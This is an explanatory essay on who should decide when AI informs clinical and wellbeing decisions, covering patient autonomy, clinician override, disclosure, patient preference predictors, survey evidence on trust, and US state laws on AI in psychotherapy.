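# Who decides when AI informs clinical and wellbeing decisions: patients, young people, clinicians and developers

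## The decisions at issue and the people who could make them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are now involved in many decisions about people's health and wellbeing. Some recommend treatments to doctors or flag patients at risk, a few renew prescriptions, and chatbots talk with millions of people about their mental health. Over the past half-century, Western medicine has moved authority over treatment from doctors towards patients. AI has reopened the question of who should decide, because the companies that build these systems now also influence the choices, and because some systems can act without waiting for a person's approval. Medical ethics, law and a growing number of experiments bear on that question and on who should answer for the result.

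### One case, five decisions

In an invented case, 16-year-old Leah is using a wellbeing app late on a school night to talk about her week. The app estimates a 12% chance that she will harm herself in the next seven days. It could then offer her a calming exercise, urge her to call someone, tell a parent, or alert her school counsellor.

If the estimate is well calibrated, about twelve in every hundred users with Leah's score will harm themselves within the week. An app that messaged a parent every time would therefore reach about seven families whose child was not going to come to harm for each one whose child was. Whether the app should do this depends on how much harm comes from sending an unneeded message and from failing to send a needed one, and the 12% estimate measures neither.

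It is tempting to ask who decides "about Leah", as if there were one decision. There are at least five:

- Whether to use AI at all. Leah may have downloaded the app herself, or her school may have bought it for every pupil. Legislators can get there before either of them. Nevada prohibits companies from making AI mental health chatbots available, while Utah permits them if the chatbot discloses that it is AI, according to the National Law Review's 2026 survey of state law.
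- What the system aims at and where its threshold lies, meaning the level of estimated risk at which it flags a case or acts. A threshold of 10% catches Leah and a threshold of 15% misses her. Someone at the company usually picks the number, months before she opens the app.
- What the system concludes. The 12% comes out of a model, but a person can have the standing to revise it or throw it out. A counsellor who has known Leah for two years might think 2% nearer the mark, or 40%.
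- What to do about it. Leah could choose among the four options herself, a counsellor could choose for her, or the software could run one of them automatically.
- Who learns of it. Leah could do the exercise with nobody else any the wiser, or do the same exercise while a copy of her score goes to the school.

American state laws already treat some of these decisions separately. Colorado and Maine let a therapist use AI to draft treatment plans and recommendations if the therapist reviews and approves them. This leaves the choice of action to a person but doesn't restrict what the AI may conclude. Illinois has a similar rule but also forbids therapists to use AI to detect emotions or mental states, even if they review the results. Producing a score like Leah's could therefore violate the Illinois rule before anyone acted on it.

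The choice of aim is the easiest of the five to overlook. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments by how far they lengthened life and ignored quality of life. The paper calls this "machine paternalism", because the programmers' values replace the patient's. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, raise the same worry with a hypothetical case. Alice has advanced cancer and wants to live six more months, until her granddaughter's birth. Her doctor favours chemotherapy, but an algorithm that maximises quality-adjusted life-years (years of life weighted by their quality) favours palliative care. Because the algorithm does better than doctors on average, he recommends palliative care. Nobody can tell why the algorithm favoured it. It may have given no weight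 to the birth, or the data may have indicated that chemotherapy would cause severe suffering, or that Alice would die before the birth either way. So even a patient who knows the system's aim can't tell whether its recommendation suits her.

### Authority, influence and responsibility

Decision authority is the recognised standing to make a choice that others must respect or carry out. Expertise alone doesn't confer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. Its example of theoretical authority is a doctor's diagnosis. The encyclopedia also notes that a layman is free to take or leave an expert's advice. Similarly, an accurate risk score gives Leah's counsellor a reason to think Leah may be in danger, but it doesn't by itself oblige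 anyone to act.

Most theorists of practical authority hold that a legitimate directive binds because of who issued it, whatever its content. A competent patient's refusal of surgery is similar, since the surgeon must respect it even if she thinks the reasons are poor. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024), an essay from the University of Tübingen, argues that patients may decide against rational reasons, even arbitrarily, whereas doctors have discretion only because it serves the patient's health and wishes. If some other means served these better, the doctor's discretion could rightly shrink, though the essay holds that doctors still need it with today's tools. If that is right, proof that an AI system outperforms doctors would weaken the doctor's claim to decide but not the patient's.

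Influence is the power to change what someone chooses without the authority to choose for them. It can be considerable. An app that urges Leah to call a friend has no authority over her, but at one in the morning its wording may affect her choice more than anything her parents said at dinner.

Fogal and Schwan, in *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity*, use "decisional authority" in a factual sense. A patient has it if her decision will in fact determine which option prevails. Whether she should have it is a separate question. The gap between having authority and being entitled to it is wide for automated systems. If the app messages Leah's mother on its own, the software's output has in fact settled the matter, though perhaps nobody ever argued that it should.

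The word "responsibility" has several senses. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, distinguishes them using the example of a guest who knocks over a vase at a party. The guest is causally responsible because his bump explains why the vase broke. He is legally responsible if a court can make him pay. He is morally responsible if the host may fairly resent or rebuke him for it, as she might if he did it out of malice. Tognazzini also identifies role responsibility, the duties that come with a position, such as a parent's duty to care for a child.

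Suppose the app offers Leah only the exercise, and two days later she hurts herself. The threshold is part of the causal explanation. Her counsellor had a role responsibility for her welfare but never saw the score. A court might find the company liable even if the engineers who set the threshold did careful, defensible work and deserve no blame. A friend who read Leah's messages and dismissed them may deserve blame, even though no court would assign it.

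According to *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, responsibility usually depends on how much control a person had and how far they could foresee the outcome. In a hospital, the paper says, responsibility generally rests with the treating clinician, unless the technology fails in a way the clinician could not have foreseen or discovered. This rule doesn't settle who is responsible in Leah's case, because she has no treating clinician. When there is a treating clinician, the rule can make them a "liability sink", someone who bears the legal blame for a system's errors despite having little control over them.

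### Capacity, consent and four kinds of doctor

A person's authority over her own treatment normally depends on whether she has the capacity to make a particular decision at a particular time. The standard account, which Fogal and Schwan trace to Grisso and Appelbaum, lists four abilities: understanding the relevant information, appreciating one's own condition and situation, reasoning about the options, and communicating a decision. These abilities come in degrees, but a person either has capacity or lacks it, so somebody has to set a threshold. The law presumes that adults have capacity, but incapacity is common in some groups. A meta-analysis that Fogal and Schwan cite found it in 2.8% of healthy elderly adults, 26% of medical inpatients and 44% of nursing home residents.

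Capacity also varies with the decision and the circumstances. Someone may be able to reason about going home from hospital but not about whether to prolong her life, and tiredness or distraction can take away an ability at night that she will have back by morning. This matters for a teenager typing to an app in bed. The usual view, which some philosophers reject, is that the threshold for capacity also rises with the stakes. Leah could then have capacity to turn down a breathing exercise but, in the same minute, lack capacity to turn down all outside help. Clinicians and courts still use the standard notion of capacity, but Fogal and Schwan think it obscures the real ethical reasons for letting someone decide or not, and would replace it altogether.

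If a patient lacks capacity, someone else decides, usually a relative, though the patient's wishes still count. The law presumes that children have capacity only sometimes and under certain conditions. Under the English test of Gillick competence, for example, a child under 16 can consent to treatment if they have sufficient understanding.

Through informed consent, a patient with capacity permits a treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* sets out a four-part checklist that many health professionals use: the patient has capacity, the clinician discloses all the relevant information, the patient understands it, and she chooses voluntarily. Tapping "I agree" when installing an app fits this checklist poorly. Even if Leah read the terms, agreeing in September to talk to the app is a different choice from agreeing in November that it may write to her mother.

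Consent can be a simple yes or no, but shared decision-making requires the clinician and patient to choose together, combining medical evidence with the patient's values. How much more this requires than consent depends on one's view of the doctor's role. The usual reference on that role is still Emanuel and Emanuel's *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992), in which four imagined doctors advise the same woman, who is 43, recently divorced and newly back at work, with a breast tumour that has not spread.

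| Model | The patient's values | The doctor's role | What the doctor tells her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Objective, and the same as the doctor's | Guardian | Have the lump removed, then radiation and chemotherapy |
| Informative | Fixed, and known to her | Technical expert | Here are the survival and recurrence figures, and the trials you could join |
| Interpretive | Unclear or in conflict | Counsellor | From what you say, radiation suits you and months of chemotherapy do not |
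| Deliberative | Open to revision through discussion | Friend or teacher | Have radiation and join a chemotherapy trial, partly for the sake of later patients |

Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative doctor. They argue that people are often unsure what they want, and that autonomy includes the capacity to examine and change one's desires, which is easier with someone who will argue back. They concede that the paternalistic model suits emergencies and that the informative one may suit a walk-in clinic, where doctor and patient meet once. They also record the main objections, which are that doctors have no special knowledge of how health ranks against the other things people care about, and that the advice patients get will depend on the values of the doctor they happen to see. The second objection would be different for a persuasive app, because one company's values would reach every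 user.

They also objected that many advocates of "shared decision-making" had the doctor supply facts and the patient supply values, which is the informative model under a friendlier name. The ambiguity remains. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* uses the two terms as equivalents, while Muralidharan and colleagues ask for much more. They imagine a doctor who has known his patient for thirty years and tells her to trust him because he knows what she cares about. He is right, but they think he has still taken over a decision that belongs to her, because she can't see for herself how the treatment fits her values.

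In *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, the same breast cancer case and had it write a dialogue in the style of each of the four doctors. The styles are recognisable, but GPT-4 also wrote the patient's lines, so the exercise can't show how real patients would respond. The paternalistic doctor of 1992 recommended removing the lump and following up with radiation, while GPT-4's paternalistic doctor recommended removing the whole breast, so choosing a doctor's style doesn't determine which treatment the doctor will recommend.

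### Three settings

People can use the same software in quite different ways. In decision support, it gives information, a score or a recommendation to a person who then decides. The Tübingen essay mentions tools that mark possible abnormalities on a scan for a doctor to verify, and reports a broad consensus that AI should support human decisions in individual care and never replace them. In delegation, a system's output takes effect without a person approving that case first, though people may have approved the general rule and may check a sample of cases afterwards. People use a consumer chatbot directly, with no clinician involved.

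Many consumer products are wellness tools, which companies offer for general wellbeing, not for diagnosing or treating a disorder. Users may not notice the difference. According to *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, Google marketed DermAssist, an app for skin conditions, as a search tool, but some of its publicity may have led people to think the app could give a diagnosis.

Leah's app starts out as a consumer chatbot. If it leaves her score for the counsellor to review in the morning, it has become decision support. If it writes to her mother at midnight, the decision has been delegated to it. The line between support and delegation is already a political issue. On 30 September 2026, California's governor vetoed SB 903, a bill that would have banned psychotherapy by chatbot and required a licensed professional to approve an AI system's therapeutic decisions. He objected partly because the bill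 would have required direct approval even for routine screening results.

There are few good counts of how common each arrangement is. According to Pew Research Center figures cited by the National Law Review, about half of US adults reported using AI chatbots as of February 2026, and a quarter used them daily. Those figures cover every purpose, so the share who use chatbots for their health must be smaller, and they exclude people of Leah's age. The same survey reports growing use of AI within clinical care but gives no percentage. Judging by the law, delegation is probably the least common arrangement. Several states bar health plans from making clinical decisions by AI without a clinician's involvement, and from January 2027 California will bar health facilities, with limited exceptions, from using AI to do a licensed professional's job independently.

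### Five positions

Five answers compete over how to divide the authority, and each has serious defenders.

- The patient or user should decide, because it is her body and her life, and AI should inform her without overruling her.
- The clinician should have the final say, because someone with training, knowledge of the case and a professional duty ought to stand between a machine's output and a patient.
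- Patient and clinician should decide together and treat AI as one more source of information for both.
- AI systems should act on their own within limits that people set in advance, where their record is good and waiting for approval does harm.
- Developers should settle much of it through design, because they choose the aims and thresholds anyway and can test them across far more cases than any one clinician or user will see.

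## The case for the patient or user deciding

Medical evidence can't settle what Alice, the patient with advanced cancer who wants to live until her granddaughter is born, should do. She can learn from it roughly how many months chemotherapy adds and how ill it makes people, but not how many bad weeks are worth enduring to reach the birth. Someone has to make that judgment, and sensible people make it very differently. On this view, Alice has the best claim to make it because she will live with the result.

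That last step can be defended in more than one way, and AI affects these defences differently. The practical defence is that Alice knows her own wishes best, so leaving the choice to her tends to produce results she can accept. Another is that running her own life has value even when she runs it badly. Walker (2020), a philosopher at Queen's University Belfast, thinks both leave something out, because in some circumstances what matters is having the choice, not making it. For example, a patient who always defers to the doctor might still mind a great deal if the doctor stopped asking.

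If a system came to know Alice's wishes better than she did, the practical defence would start to favour letting the system decide. The other two defences would still apply, but they are harder to establish. In *Is respect for autonomy defensible?*, Wilson (2007) agrees with the philosopher Onora O'Neill that autonomous choices do not deserve respect simply because they are autonomous, and that informed consent is not the best way to respect them. Someone who accepts this can still object to forcing treatment on Alice, but they have less reason to give her a say over every tool her doctor uses. Most disputes about AI are over whether patients should have that say.

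An adult using a chatbot at home already has the authority to decide, because she can act on its answer or ignore it. Trials can test whether people choose better with a chatbot's help, but a disappointing result would mainly be a reason to warn her or fix the product, since adults are free to take bad advice from friends and books. She does not, however, control the aims that the company built into the chatbot, a problem that hospital patients had some years earlier.

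### Watson for Oncology and value-flexible AI

A doctor using IBM's Watson for Oncology first checked the details the software had extracted from the patient's record, such as age, test results and cancer stage, and added whatever was missing. Watson, trained by oncologists at a New York cancer centre, then listed treatments in green (recommended), amber (worth considering) or red (not recommended). The doctor could also open the supporting literature and look up side effects.

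McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, objected that Watson ranked treatments by length of life for every patient, and that nothing prompted doctors or patients to notice that this was a value judgement. She feared that they would treat the ranking as the correct answer. But by her own account, Watson reported outcomes as disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer returning, which isn't the same as length of life. The value behind the ranking may therefore have been less clear than her summary suggests, and a patient who asked what a "green" ranking meant could easily have got a wrong answer.

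McDougall thinks the patient's values should determine the ranking, and that it is too late to bring them in when she and the doctor discuss the list. Suppose a woman would give up three months of life to avoid spending her last summer vomiting. If her preferred option is marked amber, she has to argue against the ranking of a system that her doctor presumably trusts. McDougall gives no experimental evidence that the order of the list changes what patients choose, though it probably does.

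McDougall proposes "value-flexible" AI, which would take the individual patient's priorities as an input. This woman might first state how she weighs extra months against side effects, and the software would then rank her options accordingly. McDougall leaves the details open, including whether such a system could keep up as a patient's priorities change during an illness. She also thinks software could prompt doctors to ask patients what they want, which many fail to do.

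Software can't recommend treatments from medical facts alone, because recommendations also involve values. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that chemotherapy regimens trade comfort against longevity in different ways, so sorting them into three categories already involves a judgement about that trade. DreaMed Advisor Pro, a diabetes program, also involves a value judgement. It recommends insulin doses that aim at good control of blood sugar, but pursuing that control can push blood sugar dangerously low, and some patients would rather run less of that risk.

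Hatherley (2024), a critic of McDougall's conclusion, gives the diabetes example in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*. He notes that a textbook recommending tight control contains the same value judgement, and nobody regards textbooks as a threat to autonomy. He thinks the threat is negligible if the clinician knows what the system is designed to achieve and talks properly with the patient. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* similarly argues that doctors who understand the system's goals can explain them, so redesigning the software goes further than necessary.

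This is a good reply, but it depends heavily on the "if". *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Gundersen and Bærøe, 2022) lists what doctors must do to share a decision, which includes understanding the benefits, harms and trade-offs well enough to explain them. Doctors who can't do this with an opaque system end up asking patients to trust it blindly. Unlike a textbook, an AI system can also give the doctor a ranked list for a particular patient.

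Some indirect evidence comes from a systematic review, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, which covers 26 studies of Watson in five countries. Agreement between Watson and hospitals' own cancer teams ranged from 23.2% to 95.83%. It was generally lower for older patients and those with advanced disease, for whom length and quality of life are most likely to conflict. This is only weak support for McDougall's worry, because agreement was also lower where patients had limited access to the recommended drugs, and because the studies compared Watson with doctors, who may themselves misjudge what patients want.

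Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest a more direct test of Watson's effect on autonomy. They would use value-congruence, a measure from research on patient decision aids, in which researchers ask patients what matters to them and check whether the treatment they end up with matches. They also borrow a distinction from the philosopher Jonathan Pugh between decisional autonomy, roughly how well a person forms a choice, and practical autonomy, roughly whether she can act on it. They argue that how Watson presents its results might affect decisional autonomy, while how it produces knowledge might affect practical autonomy. For instance, a colour code could distort how a patient thinks about her options, whereas a system trained only on survival data could leave her without the information she needs to pursue comfort.

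This improves on arguing about Watson without data, because researchers could compare value-congruence between patients whose doctors used Watson and patients whose doctors didn't. If there were no difference, McDougall would have to explain why. But congruence measures whether the patient got what she valued, and she can get that without deciding anything. A doctor who has known his patient for thirty years and chooses correctly on her behalf would score perfectly. The measure also assumes that patients arrive with settled values, and Emanuel and Emanuel thought many don't. A low score would therefore be good evidence against a system like Watson, but a high score wouldn't show whether anyone had respected the patient's authority.

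### Powers to refuse, to contest and to know

Patients can be protected by better software, or by powers over how clinicians use it. The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have proposed a right to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning, which Hatherley divides into two versions. Under the weak version, a patient can refuse diagnosis or treatment planning done by AI alone. Under the strong version, she can refuse any use of AI in either, so her doctor would have to work without it.

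As Hatherley reports it, the case for the strong version rests on a right to act on rational concerns about the future. A concern is rational if the patient can explain consistently how society might end up in a bad state, and the explanation fits the science and what a group of informed people would reasonably judge. Ploug and Holm's examples include a monopoly over AI diagnosis and AI systems taking control of key institutions. Hatherley answers that this argument would justify too much. Patients have had rational concerns about managed care (in which insurers control costs partly by limiting treatment) for decades, and nobody thinks this entitles them to opt out. Once machine learning is built into X-ray and ECG machines, a hospital would also have to maintain a second set of equipment for those who refuse, with money that could have treated other patients. Ploug and Holm allow that in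 such cases patients might only have a right to demand less AI.

A deeper difficulty with the strong right is that it makes a claim on other people's time and money. A competent patient can already refuse a scan without any theory about the future of society, but the strong right would also entitle them to have the scan read without AI. That claim may be fair where the alternative takes little time or money, such as when a doctor can simply leave a program closed. The weak right looks much easier to defend. It has little to do with decision support, where a clinician is always involved, but it would apply to delegated decisions such as an automatic prescription renewal, where a person would only have to look at the case.

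When patients contest AI rather than refuse it, the AI stays in use and they challenge its output. Suppose a system advises against surgery for a man because his record lists a heart condition that he never had. To contest the advice, he needs to learn which data the system used, how well it performs for people like him, and whether a clinician checked the output. He also needs someone with the power to correct the record, run the case again or set the output aside. This costs less than the strong right to refuse, since the hospital keeps one set of equipment and reviews only disputed cases. However, the patient has to notice that something may be wrong, and illness often leaves people unable to check.

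Patients can make little use of either power if they don't know that AI played a part. Many ethicists hold that clinicians have a duty to disclose its use, and some have called not doing so a form of deceit. Hatherley disagrees and disputes four arguments for the duty, but he limits his case to decision-support software that no longer changes after approval.

| Argument for telling patients | Hatherley's answer |
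|---|---|
| AI brings risks, such as bias and failure in new settings | Hospitals should fix the system, restrict it or not use it. Doctors have biases too, and nobody makes them disclose those |
| Patients can't refuse what they don't know about | The strong right to refuse is too broad and too demanding |
| The information would change what many patients consent to | Patients' reactions don't settle what doctors owe them. In a homophobic society, many might change their minds on learning that their doctor is gay |
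| Hidden values and opaque reasoning undermine shared decisions | Textbooks contain values as well, and a doctor who can't explain an output still can't explain it after disclosing its source |

He also argues that a duty to disclose could harm patients. Most arguments for the duty, he says, are really complaints about systems that are badly designed, poorly tested or wrongly used. If the rule is to tell patients, a hospital that deploys such a system can point out that the clinician told the patient and the patient went ahead. The people who should have tested the software properly then avoid responsibility.

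This could well happen, and the pattern is familiar from privacy notices, but Hatherley offers it as a risk and gives no evidence of how often it occurs. Disclosure is also compatible with safety testing. Surgeons who explain the risks of an operation are still liable if they perform it carelessly, and lawmakers could likewise specify that a notice about AI doesn't change anyone's liability. Hatherley is right that disclosure doesn't explain opaque outputs, but it would still tell a patient that there was an output to question, and his objections to a right to refuse don't apply to disclosure. His argument also doesn't extend to delegation or to consumer chatbots, where no clinician comes between the output and the person.

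There is a much stronger case for telling patients when an AI output substantially shaped a recommendation, or took effect without anyone reviewing it, than for telling them about every algorithm in every machine. A duty to mention every algorithm would be silly, and patients would soon stop listening.

### When the patient cannot decide

None of these powers helps someone who is unconscious or has advanced dementia. A relative who decides for her is usually expected to use substituted judgement, which means choosing what she would have chosen. Relatives often guess wrong. Families rarely discuss ventilators, and relatives find it hard to set aside their own wishes when they guess.

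Bioethicists have proposed a statistical aid, the patient preference predictor, for cases where a patient can't speak for herself. Researchers would ask a large number of people which treatments they would want in various situations, record facts about them such as age and sex, and train a model to predict the answers from those facts. Doctors would then enter the patient's details and get an estimate, for example that 70% of similar people would refuse a ventilator in her condition. A personalised version would use a language model trained on the patient's own medical records and writing, so its predictions would be based on what she had said and done rather than on other people's answers.

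Either version should be compared with relatives, since neither a relative nor a model will always be right. Researchers can ask people who still have capacity what they would want, hide the answers, and have both a relative and the model guess. If relatives guessed correctly for 65 out of 100 people and the model for 75 (invented figures), following the model would go against the wishes of 25 people, compared with 35 for relatives. Even a good result would need some caution, because people in reasonable health are answering questions about an illness they haven't had.

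The main objection is that even if a model might predict a woman's choice correctly 95% of the time, she still hasn't made the choice herself. On the practical defence, which values her choice as a way to get her what she wants, this hardly matters. If her choice matters because it lets her run her own life, neither the model's prediction nor her son's guess can do that, so the objection gives no reason to prefer the son.

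A better reason to prefer the son is that some people care more about who decides than about what they decide. The woman may have wanted him to decide even if he got it wrong. Letting a model overrule him would then go against her wishes, even if it correctly predicted the treatment she wanted. The obvious remedy is to ask people in advance whether they want anyone to consult a predictor and how much weight it should carry, so that they make an actual choice. If nobody asked, it seems safer to treat the prediction as evidence for the relative to consider. The personalised version at least draws on the woman's own words, although she never meant an email reassuring her sister to be an instruction to a hospital.

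The objection to using a predictor on a patient who can still answer seems decisive, because the doctor can ask the patient, however good the prediction is.

### What adult patients say they want

All this assumes that patients want the authority. The evidence is thinner than one would like, and it points in more than one direction.

Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, surveyed 1,185 US adults from an opt-in online panel. Each participant read six scenarios, including possible lung cancer, sepsis in a loved one and a psychiatric evaluation for depression. The recommendation came from a doctor alone in two scenarios, a doctor using a risk calculator in two, and a doctor using AI in two, with sources randomly matched to scenarios. A risk calculator uses simple arithmetic to work out a patient's risk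 from facts such as age and smoking.

Participants trusted a doctor alone most and a doctor using AI least. Compared with a doctor using a calculator, the odds of trusting rather than distrusting the recommendation were 1.35 times as high for a doctor alone and 0.59 times as high for a doctor using AI. The odds were therefore less than half as high for a doctor using AI as for a doctor alone. But when asked which they preferred, participants most often chose a doctor with a calculator in five of the six conditions, with 46% to 54% choosing it. For depression, 42.1% preferred a doctor alone and 40.0% a doctor with a calculator. Across the conditions, 18% to 21% chose a doctor with AI.

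People's stated intentions to follow the advice differed much less than their trust did. The odds that they would follow it were 0.84 times as high with AI as with a calculator. This difference was statistically detectable but far smaller than the one the researchers had said in advance would matter in practice. Intentions barely differed between a doctor using AI and a doctor alone.

Hatherley wrote in 2024 that there was no evidence that people distrusted clinicians for using algorithms, as opposed to distrusting the algorithms themselves. The survey now provides some, since people had less trust in a doctor who used AI. But Hatherley was answering the argument that disclosure would change what patients consent to, and the survey mostly supports him there, because people said they would follow the advice about as often. If trust matters to patients for its own sake, the loss of trust is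 still a reason to tell them that their doctor uses AI.

The survey has several limitations. The scenarios were hypothetical, and Rossi and colleagues collected the answers in June and July 2024, before many more people had used AI. Their definitions may also have biased the answers, because they told participants that calculators can easily explain their predictions and that AI can't always do so. In every scenario a doctor made the recommendation, so the survey shows which advisers people trust, not who they think should make the final decision. The open-ended answers give some indication of the latter. When asked about their concerns with doctors, 8.4% of respondents raised joint decision-making, and only 1.4% explicitly wanted to be included in the final decision or keep control of their care. When asked about AI, one person out of 1,172 did. But people who take their right to decide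 for granted may not think to list it as a concern.

For *Exploring Patient Participation in AI-Supported Health Care* (2025), Arbelaez Ossa, Rost and colleagues interviewed 21 outpatients at a hospital in Basel and 21 professionals who work with medical AI in Switzerland and Germany, between March 2021 and May 2023. Many patients thought AI was coming whatever they said about it. Some felt too old or not clever enough to judge it, and most preferred to rely on their doctors. Asked how hospitals should introduce AI, one patient replied, "Is it my right to say?" Some of the professionals were content with this. One said that patients had no responsibility to understand the systems and that it was better to keep them out of it.

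Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues read this as a warning that patients may be giving away their power to decide without realising it. They acknowledge that their commitment to patient empowerment influenced this reading. Another reading is possible, because handing a decision to a trusted doctor is a way of exercising authority if the patient could have done otherwise. Patients in an earlier British study, which they cite, seem to have wanted something like that. They wanted to choose whether AI was used and to be able to contest its decisions, but most expected doctors to keep the final say over the care plan and to protect them from harm. The Basel patient who wondered whether it was his or her right to say is a different case, because patients have to know they can decide before they can choose to hand the decision over.

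## The case for the clinician having the final say

Many doctors, nurses and therapists think clinicians should have the final say over AI software, though a competent patient can still refuse whatever the doctor proposes. On this view, an AI output shouldn't determine anything about a patient's care unless a clinician could have rejected it.

### What a clinician adds

Suppose a program recommends doubling a man's blood pressure tablets because his last three readings were high. His doctor knows from talking to him that he stopped taking them in March, when his wife fell ill, but this isn't in his record. If he now restarts at double the dose, he may faint. *Physician’s autonomy in the face of AI support*, the Tübingen essay, argues that general rules can't cover everything about an individual patient, so doctors may depart from them and sometimes must. Under this view, doctors have no right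 to ignore an AI tool that helps patients, but they can reject its advice if they have an argument that it is wrong for a particular patient.

Clinicians also owe duties of loyalty and confidentiality, and a regulator can end their careers if they break them. In a release from National Nurses United (2026), Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's federation of labour unions, objected that AI tools are unlicensed, fall outside health privacy laws and aren't bound by an oath to do no harm. She was defending jobs as well as patients, and legislators can address some of her objections. From January 2027, California will apply its medical confidentiality law to businesses that offer health care chatbots to consumers. Licensing is harder to replace, because a company can pay a fine and carry on, while a doctor who has been struck off can't practise. That risk gives doctors a personal reason to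 take care over each patient.

Finally, a clinician can give reasons. The man can ask why his dose is staying the same and dispute the answer. A chatbot can also produce a fluent explanation, but that explanation may have little to do with how the system produced its output. People misreport their own motives too, so the contrast is less sharp than clinicians sometimes suggest. But a colleague or a tribunal can hold the doctor to the reasons she gave.

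Better records could give software much of the context it now lacks, so that part of the case may weaken with time. But a doctor's duties and licence don't depend on the doctor being more accurate than the software.

### Trust and reliance

Hatherley, the critic of a duty to disclose AI, argued in an earlier paper, *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020), that people can rely on AI systems but can't trust them. Philosophers often explain the difference by how people can react to being let down. Someone whose smoke alarm fails may be furious with the manufacturer, but the alarm hasn't betrayed her the way a friend might by promising to check on her house and not bothering, because she was counting on the friend to care. An AI system is like the alarm, however accurate it becomes. Hatherley worries that if patients have to rely on AI for medical decisions, there will be less trust between them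 and their clinicians.

Joy Alafia of the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists made much the same point in a release from the Office of Senator Padilla, saying that clients trust the human on the other side of the conversation.

The distinction seems right, but it supports the clinician's final say less than it first appears to. Someone with a suspicious lump may care more about a reliable answer than a trustworthy source. Loyalty to a patient can also require a doctor to defer. If she knew that a program read scans better than she did, overruling it out of pride would betray her patient. The argument therefore supports having a person who cares about the patient and answers for what happens, but it doesn't establish what she should do when she and the program disagree.

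### When the doctor and the program disagree

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they are about equally well informed and equally likely to be right. Learning that a peer disagrees is normally a reason to be less confident. Grote and Berens, in *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare* (2020), ask what happens when a clinician's peer is an algorithm. Two doctors who disagree can explain their reasoning to each other, and one may find that the other missed an old scan. With an opaque algorithm, the doctor has little to go on beyond its output and track record. She can't easily tell whether it has detected something she missed or made a mistake. Grote and Berens think this uncertainty may undermine her authority as an expert.

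Suppose a dermatologist correctly classifies 80 moles in 100 as harmless or cancerous, a program correctly classifies 90, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 26 moles, and the program will be right about 18 of those and the dermatologist about 8. A dermatologist who always kept to her own view would therefore be wrong in more than two-thirds of the disagreements, unless she had information about those patients that the program lacked.

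In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (2022), Kempt and Nagel propose treating the AI as a second opinion. The treating doctor goes ahead if the AI's output confirms her view and asks another human doctor if it conflicts with it.

Ruth, an invented patient, has a mole on her back. On Monday her dermatologist examines it, writes down that it looks harmless, and then runs the program, which classifies it as probable melanoma. If the program had also classified it as harmless, Ruth would have gone home reassured after ten minutes. The dermatologist instead sends the photographs to a colleague without saying which assessment was hers and which was the program's. The review takes only ten minutes, but the colleague has her own patients and doesn't get to it until Thursday. She notices an irregular border and advises removing the mole for testing. Ruth's dermatologist can check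 that reason against the photograph, which she couldn't do with the program's output. She recommends removal, and Ruth agrees.

Under the rule, Ruth worried for three days and the clinic spent an extra ten minutes on her case. On the figures above, 26 patients in every hundred would need the extra reading, which would take a specialist four hours and twenty minutes. Giving all hundred a second human reading would take nearly seventeen hours. If the colleague is also right 80% of the time and makes independent mistakes, following the majority of the three gets about 93 moles in 100 right, more than either the doctor or the program alone.

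It is generous to assume that the colleague's errors are independent of the first doctor's. Dermatologists learn from the same textbooks and tend to miss the same moles. If the colleague always agreed with the first doctor, the clinic would be back to getting 80 in a hundred right. And no one would look again at the two moles in a hundred that the doctor and the program both got wrong.

The rule also gives a busy doctor an incentive to agree with the program, because disagreeing means extra work. If she sees its output before recording her own view, she can simply adopt it, so it matters that Ruth's dermatologist wrote down her view first. And some patients can't wait until Thursday. The only doctor on duty at night in a small hospital may doubt a program's warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She needs a default, which should depend on which mistake would be worse.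 A few unnecessary doses of antibiotics usually do less harm than untreated sepsis.

### Psychotherapy laws in the American states

Some laws require a clinician to approve an AI output before anyone acts on it, while others require only that the clinician be able to override it. American states have used both approaches, and they treat an AI system's tasks differently. The table compares the main rules on clinicians' use of AI, based on the statutes that the National Law Review cites and the text of California's AB 1979.

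| Function | Barred | Allowed on conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Therapeutic conversation | Illinois and Nevada. Maine and Rhode Island require psychotherapy to come from a qualified professional. California bars AI from independently doing work that needs a licence | Colorado, if therapist, client and AI all take part in real time |
| Treatment plans | Nevada. Rhode Island, if AI would "determine" the plan | Illinois, Colorado and Maine, if the therapist reviews and approves the plan. California, if the clinician can still exercise independent judgement |
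| Detecting emotions | Illinois, even with review. Nevada | Colorado and Maine have no outright ban. California applies the same test as for treatment plans |
| Paperwork | – | Nevada, for administrative tasks. Illinois and Colorado, with the client's consent if AI records or transcribes sessions. California exempts documentation that involves no professional judgement |

The effect of Colorado's law, in force since 12 August 2026, depends heavily on how a use of AI is classified. According to the National Law Review, the law treats collecting intake questionnaires and tracking a client's progress as "supplementary support", which AI may do if the therapist takes responsibility for reviewing the output. It exempts mood trackers and guided meditation if they neither diagnose nor treat a disorder and clearly disclose that they are not a substitute for clinical care. A company could therefore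 avoid most of the law by keeping its product within this exemption.

Rhode Island's wording is more open to dispute. If software drafts a plan and a therapist adopts it after ten seconds' thought, it is unclear whether the software or the therapist determined the plan.

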